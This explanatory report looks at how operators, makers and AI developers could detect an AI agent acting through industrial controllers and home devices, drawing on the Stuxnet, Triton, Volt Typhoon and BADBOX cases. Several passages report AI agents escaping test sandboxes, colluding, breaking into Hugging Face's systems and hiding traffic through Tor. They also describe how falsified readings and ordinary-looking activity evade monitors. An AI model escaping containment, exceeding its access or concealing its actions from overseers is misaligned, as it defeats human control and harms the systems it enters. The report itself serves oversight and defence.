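# Detecting and overseeing AI that acts through many embedded industrial and consumer devices

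## Embedded controllers, and what an overseer can see of them

An embedded controller is a small computer inside a piece of equipment that runs one task, such as opening a valve or routing a home's internet traffic. Waterworks, power grids, factories and homes depend on many of them, and few people look at one directly. AI agents can now operate such equipment. An agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools, adjusting to the results. Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that AI models in an isolated laboratory at the consultancy Booz Allen moved physical machinery and adapted when something blocked them.

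An AI might pursue a goal through many small devices at once, so that no single device would show the whole activity. Here, "overseer" means anyone responsible for noticing and stopping this: plant operators, regulators, device makers and AI developers. Each holds some of the records that might serve as evidence, and what those records contain depends on how the equipment works.

### A water tank and its valve

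Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that run physical processes, as opposed to the office IT that handles documents and payrolls. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, explains OT through the control loop. In a tank that supplies a small town, for example, a sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target level, or "set point", calculates how far to open the inlet valve, and sends that command to a motor on the valve. If the target is 3 metres and the controller opens the valve 2 per cent for each missing centimetre, the valve is one-fifth open at 2.90 metres and two-fifths open at 2.80 metres. As water comes in and the level rises, the valve closes. The loop repeats day and night with nobody present.

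The controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives machinery under a program that the plant's engineers can change. If the tank stands on a hill miles from any staff, a remote terminal unit (RTU) may control it instead, reporting to a distant control centre and taking commands from it. The centre runs SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), software that operators use to monitor and command many controllers from one place. In one layout that NIST describes, the centre requests readings from each site at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new targets as required. Large systems have hundreds of RTUs. A database called a historian stores the process data, which consists of the measurements and commands.

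The operator in the control centre monitors the water only through numbers on a screen, which reach her through a sensor, a controller, a radio link and a server. NIST lists false information sent to operators, sometimes to disguise an unauthorised change, among the incidents an OT system may face. Smaller installations often have no operator screen, only a PLC running one process by itself.

A changed target is weak evidence of anything, because targets also change for good reasons. NIST describes nested loops, in which the measurement from one loop sets the target of another, so a pressure reading across town might raise the tank's target from 3 metres to 3.2.

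Hazardous plants add a safety system, with its own sensors and logic, that forces the process into a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. For the tank, this might be a float switch that shuts the inlet when the water nears the rim. The safety system is valuable because it is independent of the ordinary controller and should still work when that controller goes wrong. However, some modern safety systems exchange data with the control system they back up.

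Office computers last three to five years, update automatically, and can be restarted in the middle of the day. OT components last 10 to 15 years, and sometimes longer, according to NIST. Their owners must plan a stoppage days or weeks ahead and test each update before installing it. Many systems lack error logging, encryption or password protection, and may not have the spare memory or computing power to add them. Some suppliers withdraw support if the owner installs another company's security software without their approval. Much of this caution is reasonable, because a security tool can cause damage if it delays a valve command. Defenders therefore often watch OT from outside, by copying and inspecting network traffic without sending anything to the devices. This method, called passive network monitoring, misses some activity.

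### Devices without an operator

Home routers, cameras, set-top boxes and smart-home hubs (the boxes that connect lamps, locks and heating to a phone) are also embedded controllers, but they have no operator. No control room collects their readings, no engineer knows what is normal in a particular home, and the owner tends to think about the device only when it stops working.

A device's maker, its owner and the household's internet provider each see part of what it does. The maker can see whatever the device reports to its servers, such as its software version or, for some hubs, each command to a lamp. The internet provider can see how much data leaves the house and where it goes, but often not which device sent it, and encryption hides the contents. The owner can see the device's physical behavior, such as whether a lamp is on. Combining these views would require cooperation among parties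 who otherwise have little to do with one another, and households would have an obvious privacy objection.

The maker does have one advantage over a water company. A popular router may run the same software in a million homes, so an unusual one is easier to pick out than it would be among a water company's controllers, which vary in make and age. This helps much less if all the routers change together, for example after an update.

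### Is it abnormal, does it have a goal, and is it an AI?

An overseer who suspects a problem needs to find out whether anything abnormal is happening, whether something is pursuing a goal, and whether that something is an AI. The answer to one of these questions can be yes while the answer to another is no.

Abnormality is the easiest to test for. An anomaly detector records normal behaviour for a while as a baseline, then raises an alarm when behaviour departs from it, so it needs no description of any known attack. *Securing Manufacturing Industrial Control Systems* (McCarthy, Powell and colleagues, 2020) reports tests at NIST of four commercial products on a pair of robot arms and a simulated chemical plant, in which the products detected 16 classes of anomaly. The scenarios for the product that worked from process data included a failed door sensor, an overheated work area and false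 values sent to the PLC. The product was meant to raise an alert for all three, although the first two look like breakdowns and the third looks like an attack. McCarthy and colleagues add that people would typically take a deviation in process data for an operational problem. They would usually be right. For example, a town's water tank might be 20 centimetres low at seven in the morning because many people are showering, because the tank is leaking or because its sensor has drifted.

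A system's behaviour is goal-directed when the system keeps working towards the same end and changes its means when blocked. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of agency, but this plain one is enough for these cases. A thermostat is borderline. It holds a room at 20 degrees in any weather, and runs the heater for longer if someone opens a window. But if the heater is disconnected, the thermostat keeps sending the same signal. It has an end, in a weak sense, but only one means of reaching it. The same is true of the controller on the water tank.

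In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their isolated environments during internal tests of hacking ability and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 test problems, and 93 per cent of the problems that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up on a problem, even one that appeared impossible, and some turned to increasingly risky strategies outside the bounds of the test.

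To see this from the outside, an overseer needs more than a single reading. They need a series of attempts and a record of what happened when something stood in the way. This is harder with many devices. Suppose the tanks of forty towns all begin to fill an hour earlier than they used to. Each operator sees a small shift with several ordinary explanations. Someone with all forty records would see that the shifts were too similar to be chance, but still could not tell an intruder from a new night tariff for electricity. An operator could learn more by restoring the old schedule. Scheduling software that follows the tariff would bring back the early start in the same way every time, much like the thermostat, while an intruder shut out of the schedule might turn up somewhere else.

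It is often impossible to tell at the device whether an intruder is an AI, because a valve command has the same form whoever sends it. Detecting an AI also would not show whether it is hostile or whose goals it serves. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), who study the detection of AI-run cyberattacks, point out that companies deploy legitimate AI agents in their networks, and a hostile one may blend in with them. Human attackers can also use AI for their own goals. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) covered a US government warning about attackers who use AI to write scripts against a common family of PLCs.

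The distinction hardly matters to an operator whose tank is about to overflow, since she shuts the valve either way. It matters afterwards, for deciding whether an AI company might hold records of the event and whether the same thing could be happening at many other sites.

### Where the AI might run, and where it would leave traces

The simplest arrangement is one model on a remote server that commands many devices over the internet. A model could also run on the devices themselves, or more plausibly beside them. A PLC too limited to run a security program can't run a large AI model, but a plant server or a powerful home hub might run a small one. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect that AI-powered malware could operate inside a victim's network with little or no outside contact. Several agents could also share the work. In the Hugging Face incident, Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200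 agents in separate environments that helped one another cheat on the tests, and 700 of them joined the attack.

Traces of the AI's activity could appear in network traffic, process data, device logs and the AI provider's records. Which of these are useful depends on how the system is set up.

Network traffic is most informative when the model runs remotely, because every command then has to cross the network. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes a case at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, in which an agent under test tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. The agent's use of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, first alerted the institute. A monitor at the plant's boundary would pick up much less from a model that runs inside the plant and seldom contacts the outside. An overseer could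 still examine traffic between machines inside the plant, if anyone was recording it.

Process data is useful because physical effects have to show up somewhere, wherever the AI runs. In the tank example, the water flowing in minus the water flowing out must equal the change in the volume stored. If the floor of the tank measures 100 square metres and the flow meters show 20 cubic metres an hour more coming in than going out, the level should rise by 20 centimetres an hour. A level reading that stays flat means a leak, a broken meter or a false reading. The check works only to the extent that the measurements are independent of each other, and it doesn't show who is responsible. A home router only moves data, so it has no comparable physical process to check.

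Device logs are sparse on embedded controllers, where an overseer would want them. McCarthy and colleagues tested monitoring software that runs on or near the equipment and records logins, running programs, processor load and whether anyone has attached removable storage. In their trial, the software monitored ordinary Windows and Linux computers in the two test systems. Logs from the computers around a PLC are valuable because they can show that someone changed its program, but they record activity on those computers, not on the PLC itself.

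Of the four, only the AI provider's records can bear directly on goals. When a model runs on a company's own servers, the company can keep the model's instructions, the tools it used and its chain of thought, which is the text it writes while working out what to do. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) treats tool use and chains of thought as evidence of why an incident happened, and cites a test in which an agent's plan to cheat was plain in its chain of thought. OpenAI's account of July 2026 includes a similar example, in which one agent wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." But these records may be missing or fragmentary. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn of freely available models on private hardware, out of any provider's reach, and of operations that spread their steps over several companies' models, so that no single observer has enough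 information.

The Hugging Face incident is the best available example of how such records fit together, because both sides published accounts. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring flagged the intrusion by correlating several warning signals. Its staff then used AI to review more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had run the whole operation. They could not tell which model was involved, and they did not explain the operation's aim. OpenAI began its own investigation after a security alert on July 19, and on July 20 it connected its own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the two disclosures, published five days apart, as accounts of the same intrusion from opposite sides.

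Having the records was not enough, either. OpenAI says that in late May one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages for each other, and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not realize how much this mattered. All of this happened on servers, which keep far better logs than a pump station does. An operator with forty tanks and a data historian would start with far fewer than 17,000 events.

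### The public record so far

News searches up to early December 2026 found no public case of an AI acting through a fleet of industrial or domestic controllers towards an end that no person asked for. Techdirt objects to the popular word "rogue" for such behaviour because it treats software as a person. The question here does not depend on what, if anything, an AI wants.

The publicly known incidents involved systems other than embedded controllers. Techdirt counted three major ones by September 9: the Hugging Face attack, the attempt on the software project, and a case in which OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board. In October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported others that involved financial, medical and government data. An incident involving controllers could already have happened without the public knowing. OpenAI rated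 two of the incidents reported in October critical, yet had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. By September 26 it had also notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

The remaining evidence is by analogy, from documented intrusions into controllers. People carried out most of these, and a few of them used AI. A command to a valve has the same effect, and leaves the same record or lack of one on the PLC, whether a person or an AI sends it. How soon someone noticed these intrusions, and from which data, is therefore a fair guide to what overseers could see of an AI that used the same devices.

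The analogy is weaker on the intruder's side. Mittelsteadt and colleagues observe that conventional automated attacks follow the same script on every machine they infect, so a defender who has identified the script on one machine can recognise it on others. Agents that adapt at each step would lack that uniformity, and they could work on many targets at once. However, an AI that runs on a commercial service leaves records with the provider, which helps the defender, while a human crew working by hand leaves no such records. The cases also make detection look easier than it is, because they include only intrusions that somebody eventually noticed.

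## Stuxnet and Triton: sabotage noticed by its side effects

Stuxnet and Triton are malware that intruders put into industrial controllers. Stuxnet, which became public in 2010, targeted uranium centrifuges in Iran and probably broke many of them. Triton turned up in 2017 in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Neither involved AI. Staff at each plant noticed that something was wrong but could not trace it to an intruder. Investigators found Stuxnet because it made computers crash, and Triton because it made controllers shut down. The makers probably intended neither effect.

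### Broken centrifuges at Natanz

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas in a tall tube at supersonic speed to separate the isotope that reactors and weapons need. At Natanz, Iran's enrichment plant, pipes linked the centrifuges into groups of 164, called cascades, and PLCs ran their motors and valves.

Iran's standard centrifuge, the IR-1, broke often. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) cites officials who put the failure rate at up to 10 per cent a year. Langner, a control-system security specialist who studied the malware for three years, describes in *To kill a centrifuge* a monitoring screen at Natanz that showed running centrifuges as green dots and shut-off ones as grey dots. Grey dots were so ordinary that they appear in official press photographs of the Iranian president's visit in 2008. Any baseline of normal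 behaviour at Natanz would therefore have included many failures.

The antivirus company Symantec found that the earliest known version of Stuxnet was in circulation by November 2007. It interfered with valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5*, it also recorded readings while the plant was running normally and replayed them during an attack, so the operators would not know anything was wrong. In the town water tank example, the screen would show a steady 3 metres while water ran over the rim.

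A later version, released in June 2009, changed the speed of the motors instead. Unlike the earlier version, it did not replay recorded readings, according to Langner, who calls the claim that it did the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. During an attack, any display of motor speed would have kept showing the last value from before it began. The motors normally run at a constant speed, so an unchanging number would have looked right. Langner could not establish whether the operators at Natanz had such a display.

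Detectors that check readings against physics are meant to catch false readings of this kind. Natanz also had cruder evidence available. The 2009 version of Stuxnet brought whole cascades almost to a stop and then sped them up again, and Langner thinks that staff in the hall could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection. He also found that one part of Stuxnet was written for particular monitoring software. If Natanz used that software, Stuxnet would have queried the controllers every five seconds for data that should not have been there. Anyone who studied that network traffic closely would have seen within hours that something was wrong, but apparently nobody looked or had a particular reason to.

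Outsiders could see the damage Stuxnet did to centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant before they knew its cause. Zetter reports in *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon* that the number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell by 984 between June and November 2009, to 3,936. The problems worsened over the following weeks. Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. By comparison, a failure rate of 10 per cent a year would mean losing about 870 centrifuges in a year, even with the peak number of 8,692 installed. Warrick (2011), in *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack*, describes how cameras that UN inspectors had placed in the plant recorded workers carrying out crate after crate of broken equipment. In January 2010 the inspectors noticed that centrifuges were failing at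 an unprecedented rate, but according to Zetter, neither they nor, apparently, the Iranian technicians knew why.

At least by early 2010, something was clearly wrong with the centrifuges, but the cause was unclear. Albright and colleagues considered a badly made batch, which would explain why the damage was concentrated in one part of the plant but not why the machines had taken so long to fail. Output of enriched uranium rose over the same months, which made the trouble look smaller than it was. Even with the malware available to study, Langner concedes that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had a different cause.

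### The computers that kept restarting

The clue that exposed Stuxnet came from the Windows computers it used to reach the controllers, not from the centrifuges. An engineer at Neda Industrial Group, an Iranian contractor, came close to discovering the malware in July 2009, about two weeks after it infected the company's computers. In a post that Zetter found on a Siemens user forum, he complained that every PC at the company was producing the same error. When he moved files to a clean PC on a disc, the PC worked normally, but when he used a flash drive, it developed the same error. He correctly suspected a virus, but he and his colleagues scanned their machines and found nothing. The discussion shows no sign that they ever solved the problem.

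Almost a year later, on June 17, 2010 according to Zetter (2011), a similar complaint reached Sergey Ulasen at VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus. A customer's computer in Iran kept restarting. In *The Man Who Found Stuxnet* (Kaspersky, 2011), Ulasen says he first blamed a Windows misconfiguration or a conflict between programs. He changed his mind when he learned that many other computers on the customer's network had the same problem, including some with a fresh copy of Windows and no older software that could cause a conflict.

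Luck played a large part in the investigation. The customer's security expert in Iran was a friend of Ulasen's, and the two worked on the problem by phone one Saturday while Ulasen was at a wedding. On Monday they arranged remote access, and Ulasen's team found the malware. The team tried to alert Microsoft and Realtek, another technology company, but got no proper response, so Ulasen published his findings. Another researcher, Frank Boldewin, then connected the malware to Siemens SCADA software, which was the first public hint that it had anything to do with machinery. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010) dates the start of the company's own investigation to July 13.

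By then some version of Stuxnet had been in circulation for more than two and a half years. Someone had submitted a sample of the early version to VirusTotal, a shared malware-scanning site, in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it. The 2009 version was much easier to recognise as malware because it used sophisticated methods to spread between computers. Langner suspects that the earlier version might never have been discovered without the later one. It is unclear when Iran worked out what was happening, but President Ahmadinejad said in November 2010 that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

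### How analysts read a purpose from the code

Once analysts had the program, they could investigate what it was for and where it had been. Stuxnet logged each computer it infected, and researchers used those logs to trace 12,000 infections back to five organisations in Iran (McCaney, 2011, *Symatec Report Shows Stuxnet Worm Targeted 5 Iranian Facilites*).

Stuxnet spread widely, but most infections did not affect any equipment. The 2009 version acted only where electronic drives were running motors at 807 to 1,210 hertz (cycles per second), according to a Symantec analysis quoted in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters*. Few machines need such speeds, so the range was a clue to its target. eWeek's *New Stuxnet Details May Shed Light on True Target* adds that the United States controls exports of drives above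 600 hertz because they can be used to enrich uranium.

Numbers in the code then began to match what was known about the IR-1. One setting was 1,064 hertz. In 2008, well before anyone had heard of Stuxnet, a government official had told Albright and colleagues' institute that this was the IR-1's nominal frequency. The highest speed in the code was close to the speed at which the IR-1's rotor would fly apart. In February 2011 the institute reported that another part of the code appeared to describe a cascade at Natanz exactly. That part was left over from the valve attack, which the 2009 version no longer carried out, and Langner considers it by far the best forensic evidence of the target. Even so, Langner recalls that for months nobody wanted to believe his team's conclusion that Stuxnet was aimed at Iran's nuclear programme.

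The plant's own data had not shown the goal that analysts found in the code, partly because the malware had falsified or frozen some of the data. But accurate readings would not have settled the question either, because they record only what happened, and a thousand broken centrifuges could result from sabotage, poor metalwork or clumsy operation. Code also shows what a program would do in situations that never arose. An instruction to leave a motor alone unless it runs within a narrow band of speeds is hard to explain as an accident, particularly when the band fits one machine that somebody had reason to sabotage. The concealment is also evidence of intent, since a mechanical fault such as a worn bearing would not make the control room display old pressure readings. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011), in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, could therefore state the program's aim as changing how controllers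 worked and hiding the changes from operators.

It is much harder to tell from the code how much damage its makers wanted. Albright and colleagues reasoned that Stuxnet failed if it was meant to destroy every centrifuge at Natanz, but may have succeeded for a while if it was meant to break a limited number and stay hidden. Langner argues for the more limited goal, because the valve attack monitored the centrifuges closely and seems to have been designed to stop short of a catastrophe. He thinks the makers wanted to shorten the centrifuges' lives and baffle Iran's engineers. This seems the better explanation, although it rests on what the program could have done but didn't.

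The code also did not prove what had happened at the plant. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the makes of motor drive that Stuxnet looked for. Langner (2011) answered "we just say we don't know" when asked, in effect, whether the valve attack had ever run on the controllers there.

### The Saudi plant's June shutdown

Petro Rabigh is a very large refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Its Triconex safety controllers, sold by the French company Schneider Electric, protected units such as the burners and the sulphur recovery system, where a failure could release deadly hydrogen sulphide gas. E&E News, an energy news outlet, compares such a controller to the circuit breaker in a house. If enough of the devices detect a problem, they stop the process without waiting for a person.

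That makes a safety controller an attractive target, since an intruder who disables it removes the plant's last automatic protection. It also makes the controller hard to sabotage quietly, since a failed attempt will probably stop the plant.

On a weekend in early June 2017, one Triconex controller shut down, stopping part of the plant. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) puts the interruption at seven days. Intruders had been in the company's office network since at least May and had caused the shutdown by accident. Nobody at the plant knew this, and the engineers treated the shutdown as an equipment problem.

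The people involved still disagree about who missed the warning signs. Julian Gutmanis, who helped to investigate the later shutdown, said in a talk covered by Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) that Schneider had examined the controller, blamed a mechanical failure and overlooked "a number of big red flags". Schneider replied that its staff were not on site at the time. It said the plant had removed the controller's main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California. Disconnecting the processors from power had cleared their memory, so the laboratory could check only whether they worked. It found that they did, and Schneider sent them back.

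E&E News reports that Schneider's specialists also ran tests at the plant, which contradicts the company's account. In both accounts, the investigators examined the controller but not the network around it. If Schneider's account is right, the laboratory result was also a warning that nobody acted on. It showed that the safety controller's parts were sound, which left the refinery shutdown unexplained.

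The intruders stayed for another two months, during which there were other signs of the attack. The plant's antivirus software had flagged a well-known hacking tool. Every day, operators cleared alerts that a protective switch on some safety controllers was in the wrong position, according to Rhysider, who interviewed several of the investigators for his podcast *Darknet Diaries*. Idaho National Laboratory later listed 41 observable signs that preceded the August shutdown and judged 14 of them relatively easy to notice, though it compiled the list in hindsight. The operators probably saw an alert that went off every day without consequences as a nuisance.

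### August 4, 2017

At 7:43 on a Friday evening, during the Saudi weekend, six Triconex controllers shut down. The engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. Each controller has several processors that check their programs against one another, and the controllers went to a safe state when this check failed. Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident* reports Schneider's view that the equipment worked as designed. That is true, but the equipment had also shut down in June, and nobody understood why.

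This time an equipment fault was harder to believe, because six controllers had failed together and their logs showed changes sent on an evening when nobody had approved any. The staff traced the changes to an engineering computer and found an unauthorised remote connection to it. Even then they were not sure there was an intruder. Gutmanis, who worked for another organisation in Saudi Arabia, told Rhysider that the plant asked him to join a call about "mechanical issues" and said it was no big deal. Nobody mentioned the June shutdown. When he asked more questions and heard about emergency shutdowns and odd logins on a Friday night, he wanted to get on a plane.

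He and a colleague, Naser Aldossary, first suspected an insider, perhaps an operator or one of the many contractors on site. They compared the program on the safety controllers with the engineers' own copy and found differences. They knew the exact minute of the shutdown, so they could focus on what the engineering computer had been doing just before it. Aldossary noticed a folder on that computer named after HP, the printer maker, and learned from the engineer beside him that the plant had no HP printers. The folder contained files that did not belong there, and the team soon found the malware. The plant's firewalls had logged both successful and failed connections, so the team could trace the intruder's sessions to someone outside the company.

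When the investigators looked at the computer again, they found that somebody had deleted the malware, but they had already copied the whole machine. Gutmanis says, roughly, that they got lucky. The plant then hired the security company FireEye, which published its first report on December 14, 2017. CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017) quotes FireEye as saying that the automatic shutdown had prompted the owner to investigate.

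### A program that waited

Investigators learned less about the makers' aims from Triton's code than from Stuxnet's. Marina Krotofil, who analysed Triton at FireEye, described it to Rhysider as a passive implant that sits in a controller's memory and does nothing until a particular message arrives. Investigators recovered no instructions for causing damage. It is also easy to read too much into code. Krotofil took "ext" in a function's name to mean "external" and concluded, alarmed, that the malware could reach the plant's valves. She later worked out that "ext" stood for "extended" and concerned the size of a piece of code.

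FireEye inferred the intruders' purpose largely from their behaviour. The intruders could have stopped the plant at any time with a simple command. Instead, according to FireEye's report, as quoted by TechTarget, they tried several times to get working code of their own onto the safety controllers, and kept trying when they failed. FireEye concluded that they wanted something more than a shutdown. Repeated attempts to get at a water tank after its operator has restored the schedule are the same kind of evidence.

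The Triton case supports only a fairly general conclusion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that the conspirators designed Triton to let the refinery run unsafely while appearing normal, which would have allowed them to cause physical damage. No court has tested these charges. E&E News, citing several sources, says that the intruders' ultimate goal is unknown.

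### Hidden at Natanz, misread at Rabigh

At Natanz the malware hid what the process was doing, and only the broken centrifuges were visible. A speed sensor independent of the infected controller might have helped. At Rabigh the plant stopped in June, which is about as clear as an industrial warning can be, so another sensor would have added little. The engineers needed a reason to look outside the controller, and a copy of its memory made before they disconnected it.

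In both cases people understandably started with an ordinary explanation, as staff at a Polish plant later did when they blamed a contractor. Most unexplained shutdowns really are faults, and a company that treated every one as an intrusion would spend a lot of money finding worn-out parts. Investigators changed their minds when a comparison ruled out the ordinary explanation. Ulasen had the freshly installed computers to compare, and the engineer at Neda had his disc and his flash drive. The Rabigh staff had only one failed controller in June, with its memory gone, but in August they had six failing at once and a record of changes that nobody had approved. Overseers of many small devices have more to compare, if they can collect the records in one place.

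### If the intruder were an AI agent

Stuxnet's makers could not steer it directly once it was inside Natanz, because the control computers there had no internet connection. They had to write its decisions into the program beforehand, so analysts could later read them. The program also behaved consistently enough to study in a laboratory. An AI agent may not leave such evidence, because it can decide what to do at each step and may have no written rule about which motors to leave alone. If investigators recovered the model itself, they would have a very large file of numbers, and nobody can currently read a plan from such a file the way Symantec's analysts read Stuxnet. If the model ran on a distant server, investigators might find only its commands at the plant. If the agent wrote short programs as it went along, investigators could recover some of them, but each might show only a single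 step and not the goal it served.

Triton is probably the closer precedent. Its code was fixed too, but the people behind it adapted. E&E News reports that when the plant tightened its logins, they found another way to keep their access. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports, citing the charges, that they went back into the company's network weeks after the August shutdown to look for records of how the refinery had responded. Investigators learned about them from what they tried, what they did when it failed and what they came back for. An overseer could study an AI agent in the same way if somebody had kept the records.

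The memory lost in June matters here too, because an agent running on a plant server would hold its instructions and recent reasoning in working memory. An operator who sensibly cut the power might destroy the best evidence of the agent's goal. Copying the memory first would preserve that evidence, but if it isn't safe to wait, the operator should cut the power immediately.

Analysts of Stuxnet also knew that Iran had a disputed nuclear programme and that several governments wanted to stop it, which helped them make sense of the code when its numbers fitted the IR-1. An AI that had drifted into a goal nobody gave it might have no recognisable enemy or obvious target, so investigators could recover every command and still struggle to see what the commands had in common.

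## Home routers, set-top boxes and smart-home assistants

Investigators could analyse the Stuxnet and Triton malware. They have much less to examine from Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese government, because it works mainly with software and accounts already present in the American utilities and other organisations it enters. It did use malware on home and small-office routers to relay its traffic, but those routers belonged to people with no connection to the victims.

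### Volt Typhoon and the KV botnet

A botnet is a group of devices that someone has infected and controls together. The KV botnet consisted of hundreds of routers in American homes and small offices. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, the hacking group Volt Typhoon used them to hide the Chinese origin of its hacking. SC Media reports that the group's traffic blended in with regular internet traffic near the facilities it was attacking.

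A utility that checked its logs would have found connections from ordinary broadband addresses, which utilities expect because their customers and staff connect from home. The household's internet provider carried the same data, mixed with the household's other traffic. Tracing the path from China to the utility required records from both sides of the router.

The makers might have noticed the infected routers if they had still supported them, but most were Cisco and NetGear models that had reached "end of life", which means they no longer received security updates. In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, remotely deleted the malware from the routers and cut their connection to the botnet. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Thwarts Volt Typhoon Cyber Espionage Campaign Through Router Disruption* dates the announcement of the operation to January 31, 2024. The FBI then notified the owners,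 in some cases through their internet providers. Most owners probably didn't know about the infection until then, since an infected router still connects the house to the internet.

Inside a victim's network, the group "lives off the land", meaning that it uses the tools and accounts already present, so its activity looks like ordinary administration. Antivirus software mainly compares files with descriptions of known malware, so it finds nothing when an intruder uses an administrator's own tools or logs in with a stolen password. Joe Slowik, an analyst quoted in MITRE's *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack*, says that the group's avoidance of custom tools affects how defenders can detect it.

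Defenders can look for unusual use of ordinary tools. An engineer's account might copy a substation's drawings at three in the morning, from a computer the engineer never uses. To notice this, the utility needs a baseline of normal activity for its people as well as its machines. It also needs logs from before the intruder arrived, or the baseline will include the intruder's activity. Getting logs that old is a serious problem with Volt Typhoon. In a joint advisory of February 2024, US agencies reported signs that the group had kept its access to some victims' IT networks for at least five years, and few organisations keep detailed logs for that long.

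The agencies inferred the group's purpose largely from its targets and conduct, which did not fit ordinary spying. According to a statement published by the US transport-security agency, TSA (2024), the evidence strongly suggests that China is preparing for destructive attacks in case of a major crisis or conflict. China denies any involvement. As with Triton, the inference is based on what people did over a long period, and no single login would have supported it.

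If a company deployed an AI agent itself, the agent would be in a similar position from its first day. The company would have given it an account and tools, so searching for malware would be no use against it.

### A Friday phone call in Littleton

Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments is a small public utility that serves two towns in Massachusetts. On a Friday afternoon shortly before Thanksgiving 2023, the FBI telephoned its assistant general manager, David Ketchen, to warn him of an intrusion, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese hackers Volt Typhoon lurked for nearly a year*.

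CyberInsider reports that the intruders had been in the network since February and stayed for over 300 days in total. Thanksgiving fell on November 23 that year, less than 300 days after the beginning of February, so they apparently kept some access after the call.

Littleton was still installing its monitoring when the FBI called. The Dragos Platform, which monitors OT networks, had been running there since August, about three months before the call, but the utility had not yet fully connected OT Watch, a service in which Dragos's analysts search a customer's data for intruders. SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* reports that the discovery led the utility to speed up the installation. Most of the published detail comes from a case study by Dragos, which sells the product and naturally describes more of what it did after the call than before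 it. The case study acknowledges the utility's small size and limited resources, which are surely a large part of the explanation.

The intruders collected data about the utility's OT systems. According to MITRE's summary, they did not get into the OT network itself, because the utility had separated it from the rest of its network. Information about OT is often stored on office computers anyway, in drawings, manuals and spreadsheets.

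No breaker opened, no pump changed speed, and nothing else physical happened, so an overseer's detector that relied on process data would have had nothing to detect. Such a detector can miss intruders for as long as they are only preparing. Littleton depended on a call from an outside agency that was already investigating the group.

### Who noticed the TV boxes

The largest consumer botnets have thousands of times as many devices as the KV botnet. Many of these devices are cheap Android TV boxes, which are often already infected when people buy them.

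HUMAN Security, a company that detects advertising fraud, observed about 74,000 infected devices in BadBox, an operation found in 2023. In March 2025, HUMAN Security's *The BADBOX 2.0 Operation* put the successor operation at more than a million devices, including phones, projectors and car entertainment systems. In July, Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) put it at more than 10 million. Some of that increase may reflect better counting. Botnets are hard to measure from outside, and the published sizes are best read as rough minimums.

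Google credits its advertising-quality team, HUMAN and the security company Trend Micro. Advertising also exposed the newest operation in the family, BADBOX 3.0, which HUMAN made public in November 2026. *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* (Zorz, 2026) explains that the boxes play video advertisements in a window that the owner never sees. They send "bid requests", messages that offer an advertising slot for sale, labelled as coming from well-known streaming apps that are not running on the box. There is no count of the devices, but at its peak the operation generated about 40 billion requests a day, more than 4 per cent of all the connected-TV traffic that HUMAN observed.

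A single request of this kind looks like a real household watching a real app, so the pattern appeared only when many requests were examined together. Nearly all of the requests to one family of apps came from a few cheap, obscure device models, while ordinary TV devices spread their requests across many apps. Real viewers would be unlikely to own so few kinds of device. For one of the impersonated apps, about 40 per cent of requests came from addresses in residential proxy networks, which rent out other people's home connections.

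When HUMAN analysed the malware, antivirus products detected almost none of its newer parts. The infected box still played films, so its owner had little reason to suspect a problem.

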